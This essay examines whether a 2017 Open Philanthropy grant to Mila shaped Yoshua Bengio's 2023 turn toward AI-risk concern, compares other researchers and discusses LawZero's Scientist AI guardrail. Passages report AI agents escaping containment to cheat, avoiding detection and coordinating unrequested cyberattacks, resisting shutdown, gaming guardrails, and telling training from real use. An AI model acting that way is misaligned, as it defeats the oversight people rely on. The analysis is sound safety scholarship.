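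Krueger replied at once, and the thread grew to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. Krueger has published his first email, so this account of it doesn't rely on memory. He complained that the research priorities accompanying the letter conveyed too little urgency. He quoted their passage on why a system pursuing a task would have reason to avoid being switched off, and pointed out that researchers had not found a satisfactory design even for a shutdown button. He thought politics was an even bigger problem, because companies and countries would gain immediately from more powerful AI and competition would push them to accept the long-term risks.

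The email contains early versions of two of Bengio's main arguments from 2023, that the control problem is unsolved and that some people would build dangerous systems anyway. This makes it less likely that the grant influenced Bengio by giving him new arguments, because he had encountered the most important ones by 2015 and they had not alarmed him.

Krueger did not publish Bengio's emails, but he remembers Bengio arguing in lab discussions that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Bengio presumably meant that size alone does not produce intelligence. If so, GPT-4 later weakened that assumption, since he thought OpenAI had built it mostly by scaling up existing methods.

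Bengio soon became less dismissive. Krueger writes in the second part of *Diary of a doomer* that by about 2016 Bengio had gone from something like "this is nonsense" to regarding the danger as a valid concern that a few people should study, though not an urgent one. Krueger was paraphrasing from memory ten years later, but his account closely matches Bengio's interviews from 2016 and 2017. It also matches a LessWrong comment in which a student in the lab said Bengio had "moved on this issue". That comment may not be independent evidence, because Krueger started his doctorate at Mila around then and could have written it himself.

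### How much did Krueger influence Bengio?

When the grant became public in 2017, a reader of *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* asked whether Krueger was one of the main people behind the safety work at Mila. Another reader said yes, and wrote that Krueger ran AI safety meetups there and had "played a significant role in getting Yoshua Bengio more interested in safety". A third added that Krueger was working with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, to help people enter the field.

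In 2023, Bengio told Obsolete that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions as a student, but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention to this".

Both accounts can be roughly right, because the commenter was writing about Bengio's interest in safety research, while Bengio was talking about the threat to humanity's existence, which he regarded as remote until 2023. A professor can decide that a student's topic deserves funding without sharing the student's fears. But Bengio was surely paying some attention in 2015, when he wrote 11 replies in one discussion, even if he mostly disagreed. He explains that he, like many people, did not want to look in uncomfortable places.

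The commenter gave no evidence and may have heard the story from Krueger. The story is still plausible, because the timing fits and nobody else is known to have argued with Bengio about AI risk so persistently in those years. Krueger probably helped make Bengio more open to safety research, but there is little reason to think he made Bengio afraid.

Their later contact doesn't change this much. Bengio thanked Krueger in his August 2023 essay, but as one of 15 people and without giving a reason. Authors often thank people who comment on a draft, so the acknowledgment shows only that the two were probably in touch that year. Krueger also initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio signed at the end of May 2023. By then Bengio had already published his argument about rogue AI, so the statement expressed a view he had reached some weeks earlier.

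Krueger does not claim to have converted Bengio. In his memoir he attributes the next big change among AI researchers to large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, not to a change in the field's culture. He had argued with his colleagues for a decade, so he had good reason to give argument more credit. Better technology had also made the danger seem closer to Krueger himself. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an article for New Scientist, he wrote that before deep learning took off in 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Hinton's course led him to expect it sooner, much as ChatGPT did for Bengio ten years later.

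Krueger is now a professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, and has become more outspoken. He has warned that slowing AI development would not be enough to avoid disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

### Did the grant pay for Krueger or his meetings?

The grant could have influenced Bengio through Krueger only if the money helped Krueger exert his influence. Most of what Krueger is known to have done came too early for that, since he arrived in Montreal four years before the grant and started arguing with Bengio two years before it. The meetups were apparently under way when the award became public, so the grant probably did not start them, though it could have helped keep them going.

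The grant might have paid for part of David Krueger's doctorate. According to his Mila staff profile, he did his graduate work with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. Courville supervised his doctorate at Mila. Krueger was the sort of student Open Philanthropy hoped to support, and he was at the right university in the right years. But no public record shows that the grant paid him, and his 2020 paper on hidden incentives lists no funder.

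If the grant did pay Krueger, it is unclear how much difference that made. Mila had plenty of other money for students, and he had come into the field because of AI risk, so he would probably have stayed and kept arguing anyway. But safety money could have let him spend his working hours on the subject instead of a more conventional thesis topic. That might have made his arguments better informed and Bengio more inclined to listen.

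The grant could also have paid other students who influenced Bengio. This is hard to rule out, because he may never have known or cared which of his funds supported them. But when Bengio explained how he used to think about the risk, he singled out Krueger, whose views were settled long before 2017.

### Making safety a normal subject at Mila

The grant might have mattered even if it didn't change Bengio's mind before 2023. Keeping safety research going around him would have been enough, if it meant that when ChatGPT shortened his timeline, he could quickly work out the implications and knew whom to ask.

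His quick response to GPT-4 fits this. Within about ten weeks of its release, he had published both his proposal for safer AI and his formal argument about loss of control. Someone new to the subject would probably have needed longer. He had already done some reading about the risks by then, and he told Obsolete that people have to do such reading before they start to understand them.

However, most of his preparation that can be traced came from Krueger's emails, the Asilomar conference, Russell's book and the long debate with LeCun. The grant paid for none of these, as far as anyone knows. It also did little to make safety respectable in machine learning as a whole. Krueger credits the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference, both in 2016, with bringing the subject some legitimacy.

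The new respect was also fairly limited. Krueger describes telling strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone. They would politely say that was cool, as they might to a member of a cult, and then talk about their own research. He told parliament that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up.

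These two descriptions are consistent if technical safety work became acceptable while talk of extinction did not. The papers traced to the grant are all technical safety work, on topics such as unpredictable rewards and unreliable experiments. A lab could produce many such papers without anyone discussing whether AI might end humanity. In autumn 2023, Bengio guessed that about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to that question, and that perhaps 5% did by then. He was laughing as he said it, but he did not say his own institute was an exception.

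The grant made Bengio the public leader of an AI safety project, which a book or an email could not have done. One LessWrong commenter called this "the really good news", because he was so credible in deep learning. A scientist in that position has a reason to keep up with the subject, to accept invitations such as the one to Puerto Rico in 2019, and perhaps to evaluate a preprint of *Human Compatible*. He may even have got to see the preprint partly because people knew him as a sympathetic researcher with a safety grant, in which case the grant played a small part in the book's influence on him. But this is a guess, and Bengio had come across Russell's ideas at Asilomar before he had the grant.

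### Did Bengio's interest lead to the grant?

The order of events suggests that Bengio's interest helped produce the grant. He was dismissive of AI risk in early 2015 but thought safety research worthwhile by about 2016. He was talking about a grant at Asilomar in January 2017, and Open Philanthropy found that he shared much of its outlook before funding him. The first large change in his opinion had therefore happened by July 2017.

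If Krueger and the conference raised his interest, and that interest led him both to apply for safety money in 2017 and to take the danger seriously once it seemed close, then the grant and the warnings have a common cause. They would appear connected even if the money had no effect on his views.

There is good evidence that Bengio's interest came before the grant, including his own interview with Conn and Open Philanthropy's account of the grant. The cause of that interest is less certain. Bengio said that Asilomar had left a strong impression on him, but the evidence that Krueger influenced him comes from an unnamed commenter and from the memoir, in which Krueger reports that Bengio softened but does not say that he himself was the reason.

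A grant can strengthen the interest that led to it, but Bengio's interest in AI risk doesn't seem to have grown much between 2017 and 2022. According to Krueger, Bengio thought around 2016 that the problem was real but not pressing, and he still held roughly that view when ChatGPT came out. The main exception was in 2019, when he became more concerned, and he attributed that to Russell's book. If regular contact or research under the grant had been making him more worried, his public statements should have shown some sign of it by the time the grant ended.

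That makes preparation the most plausible influence, since it is the only one that does not require his views to have changed during the grant. It is also the hardest to test. He stayed mildly concerned for years and then reacted quickly in 2023. This fits the idea that the money kept his interest from fading, but his interest might have lasted without it. The evidence supports at most a small contribution, in which the grant gave a busy scientist a reason to keep in touch with a subject he did not yet consider urgent.

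## Would he have changed his mind without the grant?

We can't observe how Bengio's views would have developed without the grant, but comparing him with other researchers gives some evidence. Hinton and LeCun shared his Turing Award and saw the same AI systems, apparently without any money from Open Philanthropy. Pineau and Precup, both McGill professors, shared his grant. If the money changed Bengio's mind, Pineau's and Precup's reactions to ChatGPT should have been closer to his than Hinton's and LeCun's were.

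### Hinton reached the same conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed at almost the same time as Bengio. He had worked at Google since 2013 and does not appear to have received an Open Philanthropy grant before he changed his mind. TIME (2023) placed his "slow eureka moment" in February 2023. Hinton had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. That month he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just hadn't reached the same scale.

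In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. According to Fortune (2023), he told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI will be more intelligent than people. The change may have been less sudden, since The San Juan Daily Star traced it to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems with much more data. In both accounts, progress in AI changed his mind.

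Hinton explained his reasons at a conference that week, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that systems like GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain, but had a thousand times as much knowledge as a person and were starting to do commonsense reasoning. He added that many copies of a system could share whatever one of them learned. He worried that someone would let AI create its own subgoals, and that it would quickly realise that gaining control helps with other goals. This is instrumental convergence, which Russell had explained to LeCun in 2019 with the coffee robot example. Hinton had arrived at the central argument about loss of control without a safety grant. He has since put the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

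Hinton's case is the best evidence that Bengio could have changed his mind without the grant. Both men had helped found deep learning, and they reached much the same conclusion within a few months of each other. Their conclusions were not independent, because Bengio took part of his argument about superhuman AI from a talk Hinton gave in May. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March, so Hinton's public warnings can't have started his shift.

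Hinton later received money from the same donors. In January 2026 Good Ventures gave US$700,000 to support his work as an ambassador for AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The foundation has now funded both Hinton and Bengio, who are both worried about AI, but Hinton had been giving warnings for more than two and a half years before the gift.

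The same caution applies to another award to Mila. Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years for the institute's AI safety research, separately from the 2017 grant. The public list that had only two grants to Mila omitted this award, so the funder may have renewed its support after all. The date is unclear. If the award came after the 2023 shift, it may be a result of Bengio's new views and can't have caused them. If it came before, Mila had nearly twice as much safety money from Open Philanthropy as the 2017 grant alone suggests.

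### LeCun saw the same systems and stayed calm

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears for humanity's existence "preposterous" (TIME, *Yann LeCun*). He did not sign the May 2023 statement on extinction (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*), and he spoke out against a moratorium on AI development (Landymore, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*). Lowey (2024) wrote in *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain* that LeCun treats the risk as essentially a solvable engineering problem, which is close to what LeCun had argued on Facebook in 2019.

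So ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not enough to alarm every founder of deep learning. Part of the explanation may be LeCun's timeline. Bengio had told the Senate that it was much like his own, but according to Owen in *AI's existential risks*, Bengio named two differences between them in 2024: the time frame and whether industry could contain the danger. Bengio said they agreed the danger was possible.

LeCun's employer may also have influenced what he said. Owen reported Bengio's concern that executives like LeCun might be downplaying the risk, and Hinton left his own employer before he spoke out. But LeCun told TIME that staying silent was "not so much my style", and his opinions have been consistent for years, so he probably means what he says. A grant from Open Philanthropy can't explain the difference between him and Hinton.

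### Pineau and Precup had the same grant

Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta until May 2025 while keeping her post at McGill, has been openly sceptical. In University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, she counted the idea that AI will dominate humanity among "science-fiction scenarios" and said there was "no realistic mechanism" to suggest that this was the most likely outcome. She argued that such scenarios assume sustained exponential growth, which is rare in the physical world, and that AI may run short of energy. She called declarations of an imminent technological apocalypse "irresponsible".

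Her argument doesn't fully address Bengio's case for precautions, which doesn't depend on loss of control being the most likely outcome. She and Bengio seem to disagree about both how likely the danger is and how likely it has to be before scientists should raise the alarm.

Pineau does take misuse seriously. Her lab at Meta checked whether its models could help someone invent chemical or biological weapons, and it held back a system that could copy a person's voice from a single sample. Her position is fairly close to Bengio's in 2017. She had the same grant and saw the same progress, but did not adopt his later views on AI risk.

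She has since become chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and is still a professor at McGill and a member of Mila, according to the University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*. The Logic reported that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had warned in April 2023 that a fixation on extinction could be a distraction. Pineau's employers may have influenced her opinions, or she may have chosen employers who shared them.

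Doina Precup has no known public position on catastrophic risk. Neither she nor Pineau is among the several hundred signatories listed first in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Those signatories include Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, David Krueger, and Pineau's former student Ryan Lowe.

The grant was probably a larger part of Precup's research budget than of Bengio's. In May 2017 she received a federal research grant of C$355,000 over six financial years, or about C$59,000 a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Learning good representations for and with reinforcement learning*. If she and Pineau split their share of the Open Philanthropy money evenly, it gave her US$100,000 a year, or about C$133,000. So if safety funding alone made researchers fear AI, she and Pineau should have been likely to fear it too. But Open Philanthropy planned to have its regular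 conversations with Bengio, so the two women may have had less contact with the funder than he did.

Working at Mila didn't determine whether a researcher worried about existential risk from AI either. Two other professors there, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, responded to the May 2023 statement with an article titled *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

### Other professors with Open Philanthropy money

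The funder's other academic grantees were also divided. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan shared a grant at Berkeley in 2017. Dragan signed the extinction statement and later joined Google DeepMind. Neither Levine nor Percy Liang of Stanford, whose grant was similar to Bengio's, is among the signatories listed first. Jacob Steinhardt signed, and his research at Berkeley had received $1,111,000 over three years from December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*.

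| Researcher | Open Philanthropy money before 2023 | Signed the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes, for his centre at Berkeley | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Yes | Yes |
| Joelle Pineau | Yes | Not among those listed first |
| Doina Precup | Yes | Not among those listed first |
| Sergey Levine | Yes | Not among those listed first |
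| Percy Liang | Yes | Not among those listed first |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None known | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | None known | No |

Half of the eight grantees signed, and so did one of the two researchers without a grant. These numbers are far too small to show that the money made no difference. If LeCun had signed, both researchers without grants would have been signatories, and the same comparison would suggest that Open Philanthropy's money made people less worried.

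A signature is also an imperfect measure of concern. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley is not among the signatories listed first, but he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI and that this could end in human extinction. Signing doesn't show a change of mind either, since Russell was campaigning on the subject long before 2023 and Steinhardt was working on AI safety by 2016.

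Even with a much larger table, it would be hard to isolate the grant's effect, because Open Philanthropy chose researchers who were already interested in safety, including Bengio. It described Pineau and Precup as "also interested" in his agenda. The researchers also differ in temperament, employer, and how many safety arguments they had heard.

A fairer test would compare researchers who narrowly won safety funding with those who narrowly missed it. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which turned down most of its applicants, would be a good place to start.

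For now, the individual cases are more useful than the totals. Hinton, a founder of deep learning, became alarmed without a grant, while Pineau, a grantee, saw the same progress and remained sceptical. A grant was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for such a change in general, though it could still have been what changed Bengio's mind.

### Three kinds of credit

The grant could deserve credit for Bengio's shift in different ways:

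- **Causing it:** without the grant, he would still have regarded catastrophic risk as distant at the end of 2023.
- **Bringing it forward:** he would have changed his mind anyway, but later.
- **Making the result better informed:** he would have changed his mind at the same time, but his warnings and proposals would have been worse.

Hinton went public about five weeks after Bengio signed the pause letter, and Bengio did not concentrate on loss of control until May. If Hinton is any guide, the grant might have brought Bengio's shift forward by a few weeks or months. That could still matter, since governments were just starting to take notice, but much less than a gain of several years would.

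It is more plausible that the grant made Bengio better informed than that it changed his mind. In May 2023, Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution to push, but he did not. That same month, Bengio published a proposal for AI without goals of its own. Perhaps years of contact with safety research had prepared Bengio to think about solutions. But the difference has simpler explanations, since his proposal drew on his other research, and Hinton was 75 and had just left his job. Nobody has traced any part of the proposal to work that the grant paid for.

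### A formula for causing the shift

Credit for causing the shift is the easiest kind to put into numbers. Let P1 be the chance that Bengio would have shifted by the end of 2023 with the grant, and P0 the chance without it. Given that he did shift, the chance that he needed the grant to do so is:

(P1 − P0) / P1

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of the lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking.

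Suppose the probability that Bengio shifts is 0.65 with the grant (P1) and 0.60 without it (P0). These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In 1,000 versions of history with the grant, he shifts in 650, and in 600 of those he would have shifted anyway. The other 50 shifts, about 8% of the 650, depend on the grant. If P0 is only 0.30, then 350 of the 650 shifts depend on the grant, or about 54%.

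The formula assumes that the grant never prevented a shift, and it understates the grant's share if that is wrong. The grant might have prevented one by, for instance, reassuring Bengio that other people were handling the problem. Suppose it did so in 20 of the 1,000 histories. Then only 580 of the 600 shifts that would have happened without the grant still happen with it. The other 70 of the 650 shifts that happen with the grant depend on it, so its share is about 11% instead of 8%.

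### What should move P0?

The answer depends heavily on P0, and a careless choice can give almost any result. Bengio's interest in safety already made him untypical of researchers before the grant. If we ignored that, we might set P0 at 0.05, his own guess at the share of the field paying attention to extinction risk by autumn 2023. With P1 still at 0.65, the grant would then get 92% of the credit.

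Bengio is more likely to have changed his mind without the grant given that Hinton did so without one, and that Bengio's own explanation centres on ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun's reaction makes it less likely, because he also saw the new systems without a grant and wasn't alarmed. Hinton's case probably deserves more weight than LeCun's, because Bengio had been leaning towards Russell's side of the argument since 2019, while LeCun was on the other side.

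Pineau had the grant, so her case is evidence about P1 rather than P0. Her scepticism suggests that the money alone did little to alarm people. If so, P1 should not be much higher than P0.

Some evidence that may exist in private could change this picture:

- Notes from the planned conversations could show that Open Philanthropy persuaded Bengio of something he later relied on. That would lower P0.
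- Letters could show that he received the preprint of *Human Compatible* because of the grant. P0 would then have to allow for the chance that he never read the book, or read it later.
- Records of the Université de Montréal's $1.6 million could show that he had little to do with the safety projects. That would bring P0 closer to P1.
- Bengio could say whether he would have dropped safety research in 2017 if nobody had paid for it.

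On the public evidence, an illustrative probability of 0.60 that Bengio would have changed his mind without the grant is more reasonable than 0.30. Hinton changed his mind without such a grant, so anyone defending 0.30 would have to explain what the grant gave Bengio that he would probably not have found elsewhere.

### Could a small share still justify the grant?

For a funder that practises hits-based giving, a small share could be enough. The original decision depends on the difference between P1 and P0. If P1 was 0.65 and P0 was 0.60, the $2.4 million grant raised the chance of a shift by five percentage points. The grant was then a good bet if Bengio's shift was worth more than $48 million (2.4 / 0.05) to Open Philanthropy, even if the research was worth nothing. That is a little more than the funder spent on AI risk in all of 2017, but it isn't absurd for an organisation trying to reduce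 the chance of human extinction. If P0 was 0.30, the grant would break even at about $7 million.

But this reasoning can excuse almost any grant. If a funder values a famous scientist's support at $10 billion, a $2.4 million grant breaks even if it raises the chance of winning that support by 0.024 percentage points, an effect nobody could distinguish from zero. The same argument would have justified giving $2.4 million to LeCun, and his continued scepticism would not count against it, because the funder could always say that the grant had been a good bet that happened to fail.

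Hindsight makes this worse. People ask about Bengio's grant because he changed his mind, and few would ask the same about the grants to Liang or Levine. A fair assessment would include the cost of every grant that might have produced a prominent advocate but didn't. It would also estimate P0 for every grantee by the same method, using what was known before the outcome, and compare the result with the best alternative use of the money.

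People also disagree about whether the shift was good. Pineau believes that even one alarmist message can destroy the public's trust. Someone who agrees with her and considers Bengio's warnings alarmist would think the shift did harm, and would judge the grant more harshly the more it contributed to that shift.

Open Philanthropy has not used this argument in its public account of the grant. In August 2025 that account still described only the plans and hopes of 2017. It reported no results and claimed no credit for Bengio's later views. The organisation knew about his warnings, since Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Moskovitz had signed the same statement on extinction as he had. It may have thought its influence was small, or it may just not update its accounts of old grants. Krueger also did not mention the grant when he told Canada's parliament how researchers had become more concerned, though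 his testimony was short and mostly about the danger.

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy seems to have evaluated the grant's effect on Bengio. Open Philanthropy is better placed than any outsider to estimate the probability that he would have changed his mind without the grant, but it does not appear to have published an estimate.

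## What has Bengio done about AI risk since, and who paid for it?

Credit for Bengio's change of mind matters more if he acted on it. Since 2023 he has advised governments on AI risk and designed a kind of AI that he thinks would be safer. Open Philanthropy has paid for some of this work, but governments have promised far more money.

### Advising governments

In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 other researchers posted the first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published the following May. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI safe and ethical, and said developers should have to show that their most powerful systems were safe.

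They also proposed rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities. Such rules depend less on forecasts of when that will happen. If human-level AI is 50 years away, the strictest rules will impose little burden in the meantime, because nothing will trigger them. This partly answers the worry that Bengio's case for slowing AI down relies on very uncertain probabilities. But people would still have to agree on the triggers and measure the capabilities reliably.

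In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. The report resembles the assessments of the UN's climate panel, but governments have less control over the wording. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the text have the final say. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

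An interim version came out in May 2024. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and more than 100 to the second, in February 2026. It was hard to keep a yearly report current with the technology. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, just after the experts had finished the first edition, so Bengio added a note about it. In autumn 2025 he and his colleagues published two shorter updates.

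The 2025 edition described expert opinion on loss of control as ranging from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition said that existing systems were not capable enough to cause it but were improving at the relevant skills, and warned that models could increasingly tell when someone was testing them. By September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio was discussing incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they are hard to reconcile with LeCun's confidence in 2019 that designers could easily build in safeguards.

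If Bengio had not changed his mind, the UK would presumably have found another chair. So an estimate of what his shift was worth should include only the difference he made as chair, which may be modest, and not the value of the whole assessment.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

It is harder to imagine someone else making Bengio's technical proposal. In May 2023, he first proposed an AI that would weigh many theories about the world and have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea in detail under the name Scientist AI.

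They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world), and that removing any one of these should be enough to prevent agency. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible but no goals, and it could only calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. The designers restrict both goals and affordances so that the system stays safe if one restriction fails.

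The first use would be as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. For example, before an agent could install a software update on a hospital's computers, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the update is to cause serious harm, averaging over its theories as in the 2023 proposal. If the result were above a set threshold, the guardrail would block the action, as SiliconANGLE (2025) described. A threshold that is safe for one action can be far too high for an agent that takes many. If the threshold is 0.1% and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each fall just below it, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

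The guardrail is useful only if its probabilities can be trusted. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has two main ideas for achieving this.

The first is to change the training data so that the system does not confuse facts with what people say about them. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) gives the example of a company saying its product is safe. The system would learn that the company made the statement on a certain date, and would have to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and biases.

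The second idea, consequence invariance, deals with forecasts that make themselves true. Suppose a system publishes forecasts of whether a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, nobody panics and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared error, which for a correct forecast p is p × (1 − p). That gives 0.0475 for the harmless forecast and 0.0099 for the destructive one, so a system trained to reduce this error on real outcomes could learn to cause bank runs. LawZero wants to prevent this by training the system without feedback on the effects of its answers. Training should then not favor answers that change the world.

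### Could someone turn it into an agent?

The obvious objection, which Bengio recognised in May 2023, is that a short program could turn such a system into an agent by acting on its answers. He and his co-authors now distinguish between a Scientist AI that becomes an agent by accident and one that somebody modifies on purpose. The restrictions on goals and affordances are a reasonable defence against accidents, but they cannot stop someone who has a copy of the system from turning it into an agent. To prevent deliberate misuse, Bengio has relied mostly on politics, asking governments since 2023 to regulate who can use powerful AI. Scientist AI is therefore at best a partial solution, because preventing misuse also depends on governments and companies restricting access.

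Another objection is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. The guardrail is Bengio's best reply, because companies could use it without giving up their agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that a Scientist AI could in principle oversee any agent, however it was built, and could also speed up safety research. But it also says that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard methods for training the best models. If Scientist AI falls far behind the agents it oversees, it may not understand what they are doing.

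Bengio raised a related problem in 2019, when he warned LeCun that AI judges tend to be biased. An agent that can try thousands of plans against a guardrail will tend to find the harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Scientist AI should handle this better than an ordinary supervisor, because it considers several theories at once and is meant to estimate its own uncertainty. Nobody can know whether it handles it well enough until the system exists.

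In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Like his 2023 timeline, this judgement rests partly on his confidence in his own unfinished work. It deserves a little more suspicion than the timeline because he would like it to be true.

### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, a rate of spending at which the whole 2017 grant would have lasted about six weeks.

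In August 2025 a grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over $35 million, according to LawZero (2025). In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On September 16 the two countries announced joint funding. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" that amount. LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada.

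The governments' motives overlap only partly with Bengio's. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". The governments that backed Mila in 2017 had economic aims too.

LawZero has so far produced mostly papers and arguments. In one experiment, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, including Bengio, altered the internal calculations of ordinary language models as they read a text. The researchers either blanked out some of the numbers at one sentence or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out numbers this way during training, and a model that detects it might be able to tell training from real use and behave better during training. The work is useful, but it does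 not test Scientist AI.

The evidence for Scientist AI is still theoretical. In December 2025 Bengio presented a safety argument for it in *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Such an argument depends on its assumptions, and it is difficult to prove much about how a large neural network will behave. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

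The funding is evidence that donors and governments take Bengio seriously, but not that he has made AI safer. Whether LawZero counts in favor of the 2017 grant depends on what LawZero achieves, and it is too early to know that.

### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy has supported Bengio's institutes at least three times since he changed his mind, if the likely dates are right.

The $50,000 grant for a workshop on human-level AI has the clearest date. Vipul Naik's database of donations lists it under 2023, and the workshop ran from June 22 to 24 that year. Jacob Steinhardt organised it with four others, including Irina Rish, a professor at Mila. The speakers discussed when human-level AI might arrive and how it could go wrong, and David Krueger gave a short talk. Bengio did not help organise it and was not on the programme. By then he had signed the pause letter and the statement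 on extinction and published his argument about rogue AI, so the workshop cannot have caused his alarm.

Open Philanthropy probably made its two-year, $2 million grant for AI safety research at Mila in 2024 or 2025. Naik's list of grants to Mila includes the small workshop award but not this one, which suggests that it came later. Open Philanthropy also displayed it beside an award for prizes at a 2024 conference. Neither clue is conclusive, and Naik describes his data as preliminary. The grant can't be later than November 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name. It provided $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year from the 2017 grant. If it was made in 2024 or 2025, it came roughly three years or more after the 2017 grant ended, so it looks more like a new decision than a renewal.

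The third is Open Philanthropy's donation to LawZero. Fortune (2025) also named Open Philanthropy as a donor, but its share of the $30 million is not public. Some of that share could be the same money as the $2 million, because LawZero began inside Mila and Mila is still its operating partner, so adding the two might count some money twice.

| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Workshop on human-level AI (Mila) | US$50,000 |
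| Probably 2024 or 2025 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety research at Mila | US$2 million |
| By June 2025 | Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute and others | LawZero | Nearly US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | LawZero | Not public |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | LawZero | Up to C$300 million |

The money Open Philanthropy gave Bengio after he turned to AI risk cannot have caused that turn, and it is almost no evidence of whether the 2017 grant did. Once one of the world's most famous computer scientists had made AI risk his main cause, any funder concerned about it would have wanted to support him, whether or not it had funded him before. The Gates Foundation and the German government, which had no part in the 2017 grant, also supported him.

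The first grant may still have made the later ones easier. Open Philanthropy already knew Bengio and had paid Mila for both safety research and the project on AI consciousness, so it needed less time to vet them. If so, the 2017 grant deserves a little credit for how quickly LawZero got started. It can't deserve much, because the Future of Life Institute had known Bengio since at least 2015, and the other donors could have replaced Open Philanthropy's money.

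### How much of the new work goes back to the 2017 grant?

The central idea of Scientist AI is older than the grant. It was on Bengio's safety slide at Asilomar, but he passed over it because he thought people would want AI that acts. He came back to it six years later, and his reason for passing over it is still one of the main objections to his proposal.

Scientist AI is an attempt to do without agents, at least until people know how to control them. The three papers that name Open Philanthropy went in a different direction, and two of them, *Safe Option-Critic* and *OptionGAN*, were attempts to improve agents.

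The 2020 paper on hidden incentives by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike is a closer match. They studied systems that improve their scores by changing the people they serve, the failure that consequence invariance should prevent. If the grant paid Krueger or Maharaj, this paper would be the best evidence linking Open Philanthropy's money to Bengio's current research. But the paper lists no funder, and Bengio could have learned of the problem elsewhere, since economists have worried about self-fulfilling forecasts for decades.

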